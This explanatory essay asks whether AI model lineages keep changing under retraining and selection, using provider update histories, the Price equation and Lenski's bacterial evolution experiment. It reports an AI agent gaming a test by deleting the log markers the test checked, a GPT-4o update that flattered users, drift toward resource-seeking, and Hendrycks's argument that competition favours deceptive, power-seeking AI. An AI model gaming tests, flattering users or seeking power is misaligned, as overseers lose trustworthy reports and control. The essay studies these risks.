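# Whether deployed AI models keep changing under continued selection pressure

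## What can change in a deployed AI model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text. Training sets the weights, and answering questions afterward does not change them. The same weights, run on the same software with the same settings, would behave in ten years as they do today. But people who use one of these products for a year will probably have used several different models. The company retrains, keeps some versions and drops others, adjusts the software around the model, and often releases the result under the same name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it came to ChatGPT in May 2024, each with new training, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

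"The model" can mean either a fixed file of weights or the product offered under the model's name. The product changes even though the weights never change by themselves. Whether the change continues indefinitely or levels off depends on which meaning is intended.

### Snapshots, served systems and lineages

A snapshot is a version of a model that does not change, available under a dated or otherwise unique identifier such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI tells developers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model".

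Many people, though, don't call a snapshot by its own name. They use an alias, which the provider can point at a newer snapshot. OpenAI's documentation page *Chat Latest* says that the alias chat-latest points to whichever fast "Instant" model ChatGPT currently uses, and promises regular updates to the underlying snapshot. OpenAI logged one such update on October 7, 2026. For the Chinese developer DeepSeek, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases in nineteen months behind the single name deepseek-chat.

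Users interact with the served system, which is everything that shapes an answer: the weights and the provider's standing instructions, filters, settings and serving software. This system can change while the snapshot inside it stays the same.

A lineage is a series of versions in which each inherits weights, data or training methods from earlier ones. It can keep changing even though every snapshot in it is frozen. Lineages can also merge. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, as the first to combine the training stacks of the company's Codex and GPT-5 lines. Whether change levels off is a question about lineages, but outsiders mostly observe served systems.

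### Where change enters

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes after release into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer.

The model layer is the weights. A provider can retrain them, train a smaller model to imitate a larger one (distillation), or store the weights at lower precision so that the model costs less to run (quantization). On October 3, 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, keeping the same name, with training meant to make it better at recognising emotional distress.

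The system layer is more crowded, and a change to any part of it can alter answers without touching a weight:

- The system prompt is a standing instruction that the provider places ahead of the user's text. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI used a new one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational.
- Filters screen what goes in and what comes out. Microsoft's Azure service applies one by default to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own programming interface (API) lacks, as Abraham and Bucknall point out.
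- Routing is the choice of which model gets a given message. ChatGPT's router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models; with the October 2025 update OpenAI redirected them to GPT-5 Instant.
- Reasoning effort governs how much working-out a model generates before it answers. OpenAI lowered two of the settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking on January 10, 2026, and by mistake lowered a third, "Extended", which it did not restore until February 4.

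That last slip was unintended and lasted 25 days. Software bugs can also change a deployed model's behavior unintentionally. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, that lasted from March 26 to April 10, 2026. Once a session had been idle for an hour, the bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from it. Users saw forgetful, repetitive answers and thought the model had got worse.

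Surface-layer changes are differences in which model a name refers to across products or settings. In August 2026, OpenAI retuned GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the change applied only to ChatGPT's Chat mode and the version in its Work and Codex products stayed the same, so one name then covered two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that the menu entry "GPT-6" also covers two models, running GPT-6 Sol at most effort levels and GPT-6 Astra at the highest.

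A change that someone notices in ChatGPT may therefore or may not be a change in the lineage, and the provider's notes often don't make clear which. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant "to improve response style and quality", it did not say whether it had retrained the model or reworded a prompt. Providers also make some changes, called silent updates, without announcing them. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine providers gives outsiders a way to check that the model it serves is the one it evaluated.

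### How training moves the weights

Training begins with pretraining. The model receives an enormous body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). An algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The resulting base model has most of the knowledge the finished product will have, but it only continues text. Pretraining is very expensive, so a company may build many versions on one base model.

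All training after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues to adjust the model's weights, using example answers of the kind the company wants, written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning requires only a score for each response, not an example answer. OpenAI says that its model writes several responses to a prompt, the company rates them using its reward signals, and the update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. Trainers commonly add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much from its starting point.

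Reinforcement learning is a form of selection because it strengthens the tendencies that score well. Developers also select between versions. They save checkpoints (copies of the weights at particular points in training), compare candidates on tests and on small groups of users, and release one. The next version inherits the traits of whichever model they release or build on.

The qualities a company wants in a model's answers, such as honesty and usefulness, are hard to measure, so it uses proxy rewards, which are measurable stand-ins such as users' approval, and combines several into a weighted score. Changing the weights can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an accuracy signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a user-approval signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy makes up 90% of the total weight, the frank answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63.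 With the same ratings but equal weights, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.65.

### Capability and behaviour

A model's capability is what it can do when a user draws out its full ability. Its behaviour is what it tends to do under given conditions. The two often change together, but in Claude Code the behaviour changed while the capability stayed the same. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long stretches of reasoning made the program look frozen. Users soon complained that it seemed less intelligent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights had not changed. Anyone could restore the old setting with a command, so the capability was still there, but most users kept the default and got different behaviour. Tests in March would have found no decline at high effort, but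 might well have found one at the default setting. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7.

Measurements of a model's behaviour mean little unless the test conditions are known. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He then asked the model about other matters, such as whether it would seize resources that its task did not need. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, its answers looked no different from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful; a difference appeared at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave answers that worsened steadily as the harmful share rose. These are small models and Kaplan caused the drift on purpose, so the result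 does not show that commercial updates do this. It does mean that a model lineage could look stable in one setting while changing in another.

### Where a lineage might end up

Suppose a company keeps updating a model lineage for many years, and someone measures one trait after each update on a scale with no upper limit.

The trait might level off, or it might keep improving by smaller and smaller amounts without ever reaching a limit. The two look almost the same early on. If the first update gains 8 points and each later gain is half the one before, the total approaches 16 but never passes it. If instead the second gain is a half of 8, the third a third of 8, and so on, the gains still shrink, but the total grows without limit. The two totals are 14 and about 14.7 after three updates, and about 16 and 23.4 after ten.

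The behavior a developer is aiming for can also change. OpenAI publishes a description of how it wants its models to behave, the Model Spec, and its release notes list revisions in September, October and December 2025 and August 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects such announcements, lists another in October 2026. Individual updates can also have different aims. Less than three weeks after changing the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, OpenAI released an update to make the model's tone more measured and grounded. These are OpenAI's descriptions rather than measurements, and a model can be both conversational and grounded. But a series of models steered this way could keep changing indefinitely without ending up further along any one scale.

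In reversal after over-optimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the thing it stands for starts to fall. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a real example. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, its tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. After the full release, the model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including the ratings reward. This was a single update that was quickly rolled back, so it is weak evidence about how a lineage of models would change over many years.

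Finally, random drift affects traits that nothing selects for or against, such as, perhaps, a preference for one of two equally good list layouts. Random variation in sampling and data order shifts such a trait a little at each retraining. If the shifts are independent and about one point each, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of updates, reaching about ten points after a hundred updates, in an unpredictable direction.

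One lineage can do several of these things at once. Its programming skill may still be climbing while its tone follows a moving target.

### When a test finds no change

A plateau is a state in which further updating brings no change large enough to measure, so finding one depends partly on how sensitive the measurement is. For example, in April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt capping final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, the company ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop. Anthropic removed the line on April 20.

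A test can easily miss a small decline in a model's performance. If a model gets 80% of 500 questions right, the difference between two independent runs has a 95% margin of error of about five points either way, so a real loss of three points would usually be indistinguishable from chance. Reducing the margin to three points takes roughly 1,400 questions per run, though giving both versions the same questions and comparing them answer by answer can narrow it with fewer. Gradual decline is harder to detect. Five successive losses of one point each would go undetected in every comparison of neighbouring versions, and only a comparison of the newest version with the oldest would have a chance of revealing them.

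Kaplan recommends starting with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model to measure how much apparent change is noise. He also recommends reporting, with any finding of "no change", how large a change could have gone undetected. Adding more questions does not help if they are the wrong ones or if averaging hides the changes they detect. In his preliminary run, a combined score over seven traits did not move, although two of the traits shifted clearly.

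With a fine enough measurement, the possible outcomes would leave different traces.

| Outcome | What a long record would show | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Levelling off | Gains shrink to within the margin of error and stay there | A finer test also finds nothing, although updating continues |
| Ever slower gains | Small gains add up past any ceiling that the early record suggested | Many more updates |
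| Moving target | Versions keep differing, with no lasting rise on any fixed scale | New versions do better by the new standard and worse by the old one |
| Reversal | The proxy rises while an independent measure falls | A measure that played no part in training or selection |
| Random drift | Changes have no steady direction | Repeated retraining from one checkpoint scatters different ways |

Most of these checks require testing old versions beside new ones, with the same effort level, prompt and surface. In ChatGPT, old versions can be available only briefly. GPT-5.6 Sol arrived there on July 9, 2026, and by November OpenAI was planning to retire it from Chat on December 23, according to Releasebot's copy of the notes.

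## What selection means for a line of AI models

Developers make many variants of a model and keep only a few. Evolutionary theory describes what happens when such a process repeats many times, and most of the theory does not depend on genes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies to AI three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated for natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation). Later members must tend to resemble earlier ones (inheritance). Some variants must last or spread more than others (differential retention).

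AI development meets all three conditions. Candidate models vary because developers change the training data, its random order and the reward weights. They inherit much from their predecessors, usually including the weights. Hendrycks points out that even a model trained from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before, and the theory requires resemblance, not copying.

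Differential retention happens in reinforcement learning and when a developer chooses among checkpoints, which may involve an A/B trial that gives different users different versions. It also happens in the market, where customers stay or leave, companies build on the models that sell and retire the others, and rivals imitate what worked.

Imitation lets a trait outlast the product it came from. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft gave up Internet Explorer after people stopped using it, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

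### Whole models as the unit of selection

Biologists distinguish the growth of one organism from the evolution of a population. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) makes the same distinction for AI. He calls the updates inside a training run "developmental optimisation". They change one set of weights, much as a body grows, and there are no parents or offspring to compare. On his account, the units of selection are whole trained models and the lineages they form, because these are what companies copy, modify, distill into successors or abandon.

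Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, but developers and users keep a model for other reasons, such as writing code that runs. A trait that barely affects prediction can therefore determine which models they keep.

Dalla Riva tested this with very small language models and code in Lisp, a programming language full of nested brackets. Each model's training recipe set how much of its training code kept the brackets. The test measured whether the model predicted valid code better than the same code with its brackets shuffled. Models scored about zero when none of their training code kept its brackets, 0.46 when a tenth of it did, and 0.78 when all of it did. Dalla Riva then let a simulated population of models reproduce according to their test scores, with offspring inheriting their parents' recipes. Over 25 generations, the average share of bracketed code rose from 0.47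 to 0.89. Selection between models had changed what they trained on, even though no training run had rewarded a model for telling valid code from scrambled code.

This was a laboratory population with a fixed test, and Dalla Riva thinks his assumptions fit such populations better than they fit commercial AI. Companies also keep or drop models because of running costs and business plans, and they change their tests.

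### The Price equation

In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a trait between generations:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, say a model's score for flattery, z̄ is its average over all the candidates, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A candidate's fitness, w, is the number of successors it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is positive if candidates with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. Dividing it by w̄ gives the selection term. The other part is the transmission term, where Δz is the difference in the trait between a candidate and its own successors, and E means the average over all candidates. For an AI lineage, this term includes the effect of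 further training. Dalla Riva's distinction between development and evolution applies here, because training is not itself a population process, even though its results enter the equation as differences between parent and offspring.

Suppose a company has four checkpoints and keeps the one that users like best. The numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | User approval | Flattery | Successors |
|---|---|---|---|
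| A | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 64 | 35 | 0 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 1 |
| D | 66 | 45 | 0 |

Average flattery is 35 and average fitness is 0.25. The covariance is the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages, or 10 − 8.75 = 1.25. Dividing by average fitness, 0.25, gives a selection term of 5. Selection therefore raised average flattery by five points, even though nobody at the company looked at the flattery column and the most flattering checkpoint, D, was not selected.

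The company then trains C further on users' ratings, and its flattery rises from 40 to 43. Only C has a successor, so the average of w × Δz is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and dividing by 0.25 gives a transmission term of 3. The total change is 8 points, from 35 to 43. If the company had instead trained C on examples of frank answers and reduced its flattery to 34, the transmission term would be −6 and the total −1, so training would have slightly more than cancelled the effect of selection. Someone who tests only the released versions can measure the total change but cannot tell how much came from selection and how much from training.

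Selection in a market is usually less abrupt. If the company released all four checkpoints to equal numbers of users, and their shares of users then settled at 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the average flattery users encountered would rise from 35 to 38.5.

The equation holds for any set of numbers, so it can't predict the next change unless there is some reason to expect the same covariance and the same training effect next time. It does show that selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary. If all four checkpoints had scored 40 for flattery, the selection term would be zero however much their approval ratings differed. The equation also covers traits that spread by accident, which is one source of random drift. If C happened to use bulleted lists often, its successors will too, even if users don't care about lists.

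### How fast a lineage adapts

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population can catch up after its environment changes. Their model is very simple. Each individual chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in a given generation, and those who choose the other leave no offspring. If an action succeeds 60% of the time, a population grows fastest in the long run when 60% of its members choose it. Lo and Zhao call the growth lost by behaving differently "growth regret". If p is the chance that the action succeeds and f is the share choosing it, the regret is

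R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

The regret is zero when f equals p. When f is close to p, the regret grows with the square of the distance between them, so halving the distance cuts the regret to about a quarter.

There are two measures of how fast a line of models adapts. The adaptation time is the number of generations until regret has fallen to a chosen fraction of its starting value. The adaptation rate is the exponential rate at which regret shrinks in the long run. It is the limit of −(1/t) ln R as t grows large, where R is the regret after t generations. A rate of 0.21 means regret falls by 19% per generation.

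Under Darwinian evolution, behaviours stay fixed and the better-adapted lineage slowly becomes more common. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. Under agent-directed evolution, an AI system also searches by generating variants of itself and deciding how many to try, and an evaluator picks the best. For AI, a generation is one cycle of model improvement.

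Lo and Zhao simulated a change in which the best behaviour moved from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already had the new behaviour. Learning closed a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and the agent tried one variant, which could close up to half of that gap.

| Mechanism | Adaptation rate | Generations until 1% of regret is left |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 0.21 | 22 |
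| Agent-directed | 0.82 | 6.2 |

The Darwinian and Lamarckian rates are close, yet the times differ by a factor of more than six. Selection alone is slow because a rare lineage must first become common. The model leaves out mutation, so if no member of the population starts with the right behaviour, selection never produces it. Learning avoids this delay only if it is fast enough. When learning closed a hundredth of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needed 223 generations, more than the Darwinian one.

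Search also has diminishing returns. Going from one variant to five reduces the number of generations from 6.2 to 4.1, but going to twenty reduces it only to about 3.7, because no single variant can close more than half of the gap.

When a company starts each round of training from the previous model's weights, the line of models looks mostly Lamarckian, with some selection among checkpoints. The company can retrain on last month's failures instead of waiting for a checkpoint that happens to avoid them. The models' behaviour could therefore change a lot in a few updates, and a comparison of biological and AI timescales that counted only selection would be misleading.

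### Constant and moving targets

If the target stays the same, these theories predict that progress towards it will level off. Selection has fewer useful differences between candidates to act on, and learning adds less as the gap to the target shrinks. In Lo and Zhao's model, the gains never quite reach zero, but they soon become too small to measure.

That prediction assumes that behaviour is a probability with one best value, where improvement has to stop. There may well be a level of flattery that wins the most approval, beyond which users find it grating, but programming skill has no obvious best level. We can't tell from theory alone whether a trait like that would level off, so biologists' decades of fitness measurements in bacteria are relevant here.

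A lineage can also level off at the wrong behaviour. Lo and Zhao prove that if the evaluator has the wrong target, the agent approaches it as fast as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets it there sooner. With slightly different numbers, their model also produces the reversal described earlier. Suppose the best behaviour is 0.60, the evaluator's target is 0.70, and the lineage starts at 0.40 and closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.70 each generation. After about ten generations it passes 0.60, and its true regret is almost zero. The regret then climbs again, toward 0.023, while the evaluator records improvement throughout.

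Lo and Zhao describe a real case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 research system whose AI agents rewrite their own code and keep the versions that score well. One agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the log markers the test relied on.

In the model, the population as a whole recovers from an evaluator's mistake because a lineage with the right behaviour outgrows the misdirected one. But with the numbers above, regret would fall by only about 4% per generation in the long run. Recovery also requires that such a lineage exists and that survival depends on real results. If customers choose a chatbot by the same feeling of approval that misled its developer, the market will not correct the error.

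The lineage keeps changing as long as the target keeps moving. If the target rises by one point before every update and each update closes a tenth of the gap, the lineage eventually settles at nine points behind after each update and rises by one point every time. Faster learning shortens the lag, but in the long run the lineage still rises at the same rate as the target. If the target moves back and forth, so does the lineage.

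Dalla Riva expects the targets of selection in AI to move as new benchmarks appear and users want new things. Models also move the targets, because text they write ends up in the training data of later models. He therefore limits his predictions to periods in which the tasks stay roughly the same. Those periods may be short for a commercial lineage.

### What competition might select for

The unwanted trait discussed so far is flattery. Hendrycks makes a much broader claim, that competition between companies and between militaries will favour AI systems that deceive people, seek power and hold weakly to moral rules. He calls such systems selfish, meaning only that their behaviour spreads their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend it to.

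He argues that an agent told never to break the law has fewer ways to finish a task than one told not to get caught. Breaking the law will rarely help, but when it does, the less constrained agent does better, and firms under pressure will adopt it or lose to firms that have. Similarly, a product that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds a subtler example, in which AI systems help people build successors that are more intelligent but harder to interpret, so human control shrinks as a side effect of giving buyers the intelligence they wanted.

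In terms of the Price equation, Hendrycks claims that selfishness and fitness covary positively. This is easy to expect for flattery, since people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, but much less clear for power-seeking. A system that breaks rules may win contracts, or it may bring lawsuits and a recall. Hendrycks supports the claim mainly with analogies from animals and markets and with scenarios he labels hypothetical, which do not establish the sign or size of the covariance. He also accepts that coordination between companies and countries could remove the competition his argument depends on.

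### Does deliberate choice spoil the analogy?

People design AI models and choose which ones to keep. *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans* (2023), a reply on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, criticizes Hendrycks for leaving this out. It argues that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, and that few employers look for ruthless assistants. AIs will therefore evolve to please people, for a while at least. The post calls for a formal model that includes human choice.

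Animal breeding shows that deliberate selection can still produce traits nobody chose. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with pigeon fanciers and other breeders, who choose on purpose, and he treated their work as selection. A breeder decides which animals leave offspring, but those animals can pass on other traits along with the intended ones. Breeders who selected chickens for rapid growth also got birds with leg problems, which nobody had wanted. Similarly, with the four checkpoints, the company deliberately selected for approval, and flattery rose by five points. The blog's own premise, that AIs will evolve to please us, is enough to produce this result wherever what pleases people doesn't serve them.

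Developers may also have less control than the word "design" suggests. According to TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, researchers who once spoke of designing AIs now speak of steering them.

Unlike a chicken breeder, developers can aim a change at a particular fault, add a flattery test to the release criteria, or discard a bad round and return to an old checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Dalla Riva thinks such engineering leaves the theory intact if it only speeds up the search for the same target. If it changes the target, forecasts based on earlier rounds fail. The comparison with evolution is therefore most useful for traits that a company doesn't measure and so has no occasion to correct.

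## The bacterial evolution experiment and the question of an upper limit

In February 1988, Richard Lenski, then at the University of California, Irvine, started twelve populations of *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Biologists have been measuring the bacteria's fitness since then, meaning how fast they multiply in his flasks compared with their ancestor. Fitness is a trait with no obvious best level. Lenski began calling the project a long-term experiment after about ten months, at 2,000 generations (Mauger, 2025, *'Evolution under a microscope' going strong at MSU*). The populations have now passed 82,000 generations.

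### Twelve flasks and a freezer

Each population lives in a small flask of liquid with a little glucose as food. Every day a researcher moves 1% of the liquid into a fresh flask, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold until the glucose runs out. A hundredfold increase takes 6.64 doublings, so the bacteria go through between six and seven generations a day. Baake, González Casanova and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling and simulating Lenski's long-term evolution experiment*, put each population at about five million cells after the transfer and 500 million when the glucose is gone. The transferred cells are a random sample, but a mutant that multiplies faster makes up more of the old flask's population and so tends to have more descendants in the new one.

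The strain does not exchange genes, so all new variation comes from mutations inside each flask. The medium, temperature and routine stay the same, but the bacteria still affect one another, for instance through substances they release. *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) notes that the low glucose concentration reduces these interactions but does not eliminate them.

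Every 500 generations, or 75 days, the team freezes a sample of each population at −80°C. The cells can grow again years later, so the team can restart a population after an accident. In August 2024, when most of the populations reached 80,000 generations, one was 2,500 generations behind and another was 500 behind, because the laboratory had restarted them from older samples after contamination.

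The freezer also makes it possible to measure fitness directly. Researchers thaw an evolved population and its ancestor, let each adjust to the medium, mix them in equal volumes and let them compete for the same glucose. A harmless genetic marker makes the colonies of one competitor red and those of the other white, so counting colonies at the beginning and end shows how much each has grown. Fitness, w, is the ratio of their growth rates:

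w = ln(growth of the evolved bacteria) / ln(growth of the ancestor)

If the evolved bacteria multiply 150-fold while the ancestor multiplies 50-fold, w is ln(150) / ln(50), which is 5.01 / 3.91, or 1.28. If a later population multiplies 180-fold while the ancestor multiplies 20-fold, w is 1.73.

Some biologists use a different scale, dividing the logarithm of the change in the two competitors' ratio by the number of generations. On that scale the same two results are 0.165 and 0.331, so the later population's advantage is twice the earlier one's, whereas on Lenski's scale it is 2.6 times as large (0.73 against 0.28). How sharply progress seems to slow therefore depends partly on the scale. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, warn that the choice of measure can affect the conclusions people draw from competitions like these.

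The experiment moved to Michigan State University in 1991 and to Texas in 2022, where its new director, Jeffrey Barrick, revived the twelve populations from frozen samples, as UT Austin reported. It is now back in Michigan. Barrick (2025) writes in *Return of the coli* that his team restarted it on September 10, 2025, at 82,000 generations and froze the 82,500-generation samples that November. At the usual pace and without interruptions, the populations would have passed 84,000 generations in July 2026.

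### A curve with a ceiling and a curve without one

All the populations improved quickly at first and then more slowly. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski fitted two curves to their average fitness over the first 50,000 generations. With t as the number of generations, the curves are

Hyperbola: w = 1 + 0.7007 t / (t + 4431)

Power law: w = (0.00515 t + 1)^0.0950

The hyperbola approaches a limit of 1.7007 without reaching it, with half of the total gain made by generation 4,431. Under the power law, fitness keeps rising without limit, but very slowly. In the long run, each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by only about 1.24, so the bacteria would need about 286,000 generations, or 118 years of daily transfers, to reach twice the ancestor's fitness.

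Putting numbers into the two formulas gives these values:

| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 1.19 |
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 30,000 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| 40,000 | 1.63 | 1.66 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 100,000 | 1.67 | 1.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The hyperbola and the power law stay within about 0.03 of each other from generation 3,000 to generation 40,000, or about fifteen years of daily transfers. The hyperbola, which has a ceiling, is the higher curve for much of that time, and the power law does not pass that ceiling until about generation 52,000. Some of this closeness is expected because Wiser and his colleagues fitted both curves to the same measurements.

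A difference of 0.03 is also hard to measure. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, use the logarithmic scale and estimate an error of about 1.4 percentage points at each time point, even after averaging six populations. The widest gap between the curves in that long middle stretch is only about one point on their scale. The whole series of about forty time points did distinguish the curves, because the power law fitted it much better.

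### Predicting later generations

Both curves have two adjustable numbers, so neither had more freedom to fit the data. Because a curve can fit existing data well and still forecast poorly, Wiser and his colleagues also fitted each one to the first 20,000 generations only and compared its continuation with the next 30,000. The power law predicted the later measurements accurately, while the hyperbola kept underestimating them, according to the Long-Term Evolution Experiment's *What We've Learned about Evolution from the LTEE*. At generation 20,000, the hyperbola would have led someone to expect a plateau too early.

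Lenski and colleagues then extended the test to 60,000 generations. They expected very small changes, so they ran more than 1,100 competitions, about forty for each of nine populations at each of generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They also used a bacterium from generation 40,000 as the opponent instead of the ancestor. Because its fitness was closer to that of the evolved populations, each competition could run for three days instead of one before the loser became too rare to count, which made small differences easier to detect.

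Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. The hyperbola allowed a total gain of only 4.3% after generation 40,000, however long the experiment ran. The observed gain exceeded that limit, although the difference is within the margin of error. The power law also predicted too little improvement, and if it were correct, a gap as large as the one between 3.9% and 5.1% would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time. The bacteria gained 2.4% in the first half of the period and 2.7% in the second, so there was no visible slowing, though the predicted slowing was too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

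Individual populations were less regular. One, Ara−4, gained 0.6% in fitness between generations 40,000 and 50,000, a change that was indistinguishable from zero across 39 sets of competitions. It then gained 4.1% over the next 10,000 generations. An observer with only the earlier result could easily have concluded that the population had reached a plateau.

Changing the opponent meant assuming that fitness is transitive, so that researchers can calculate how population C would do against A from how C does against B and how B does against A. Fitness could in principle work like rock-paper-scissors, where each choice beats one of the others and none is best. A population could then keep beating its recent predecessors without getting any better against its distant ancestor. An earlier study ran hundreds of competitions with 21 samples from one of the populations and found no sign of this.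 Lenski and colleagues also found that the populations' results against the newer opponent agreed well with predictions from earlier competitions against the ancestor (a correlation of 0.82).

The experiment shows that adaptation to a nearly constant environment can continue for tens of thousands of generations after it seems to be coming to an end. It doesn't prove that fitness can rise forever, because a different curve with a higher ceiling could fit the same measurements. Although the power law has no ceiling, the growth rates it predicts even millions of generations ahead are ones that some species of bacteria already achieve.

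### Why the gains get smaller

Wiser and his colleagues fitted the power law to the data and also derived it from two processes that biologists had observed in the flasks.

One is clonal interference, in which several beneficial mutations compete in the same population. A mutant with a 10% advantage per generation needs about 180 generations, or four weeks, to grow from one cell among 30 million to half of the population, and meanwhile other beneficial mutations appear in other cells. Because the bacteria cannot exchange genes, two good mutations in different cells cannot combine. Usually one line of descent drives out the other, and much useful variation is lost. AI developers can avoid some of this loss by using what worked in two lineages to train one successor, as OpenAI did when it combined its Codex and GPT-5 training stacks.

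The other process is diminishing returns. A mutation that helps a poorly adapted bacterium a lot tends to help a well-adapted one less. In Baake and colleagues' model, a new beneficial mutation raises fitness by φ/w^q, where φ is the gain it would have given the ancestor and q sets how quickly the returns diminish.

The power law follows in a few steps. A new mutation's chance of spreading, instead of dying out while it is still rare, is roughly proportional to its advantage. Baake and colleagues add that fitter bacteria use up the glucose sooner, so the daily period of growth gets shorter in proportion to 1/w and a given advantage has less time to take effect. The average rate of improvement is the size of the gain multiplied by the chance that the mutation spreads:

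dw/dt ∝ (φ/w^q) × (φ/w^q) × (1/w) = φ²/w^(2q+1)

The solution is a power law, w = (1 + βt)^(1/(2q+2)), where β sets the speed. The fitted exponent of about 0.096 makes q about 4.2, which means returns diminish strongly. At a fitness of 1.5, a mutation would add only 18% of what it would have added in the ancestor. Without diminishing returns, q would be zero and fitness would grow with the square root of time. That curve also flattens, because of the shorter growing period, but much less than the measured one.

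This short derivation leaves out clonal interference. In the version by Wiser and his colleagues, clonal interference helps determine β, and the strength of diminishing returns determines the shape of the curve.

Their model also correctly predicted that populations with unusually high mutation rates would improve faster. Three of the nine populations in the 2015 study had mutation rates about a hundred times the normal one, and these three were the fittest at all three time points. Another population, Ara+1, had both the lowest fitness and the smallest gain, although under diminishing returns the least fit population should have the most room to improve. Lenski and colleagues suggest that its earlier mutations had left few further beneficial mutations available to it. The average curve does not show such differences, and even among the five populations with nothing unusual about them, fitness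 varied by 1 to 2%.

### What the mutations add

Good and Desai argue that the shape of the fitness curve is very weak evidence of what causes it. They simulated several kinds of evolution and found that many could produce the measured curve, including a model in which mutations do not affect one another. In that model, each useful change to the genome can happen only once, so progress slows as the supply runs out, and the population eventually reaches a limit. So the slowing alone does not show whether the bacteria are running out of improvements or finding an endless series of smaller ones.

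Good and Desai analyzed the populations with normal mutation rates and found that the accumulation of mutations had slowed much less than the growth in fitness. Almost two-thirds of the fitness gain came in the first 5,000 generations, but about half of the mutations came after the first 10,000. By generation 40,000 a typical bacterium had about 60 mutations. Fewer than 30 of these should have been neutral ones that spread by chance, so most were probably beneficial. Many of the models that fitted the fitness curve could not explain so many late mutations.

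The explanation that fit both records has two phases. Returns diminish strongly at first. After that, beneficial mutations keep accumulating and the range of their effects stays the same, so fitness would rise at a steady rate. The 2015 measurements, with gains of 2.4% and then 2.7%, are compatible with this but too imprecise to confirm it.

Good and Desai had genomes from only a few time points and asked for more. *Tempo and mode of genome evolution in a 50,000-generation experiment* (Tenaillon, Barrick and colleagues, 2016) later analysed 264 complete genomes from all twelve populations.

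For AI models, the equivalent would be a record of what the developer changed in each update. If a lineage's test scores flatten, no one can tell from the scores whether the developer has run out of improvements, has turned to other goals, or is still making useful changes that barely affect them.

### A jump after 31,000 generations

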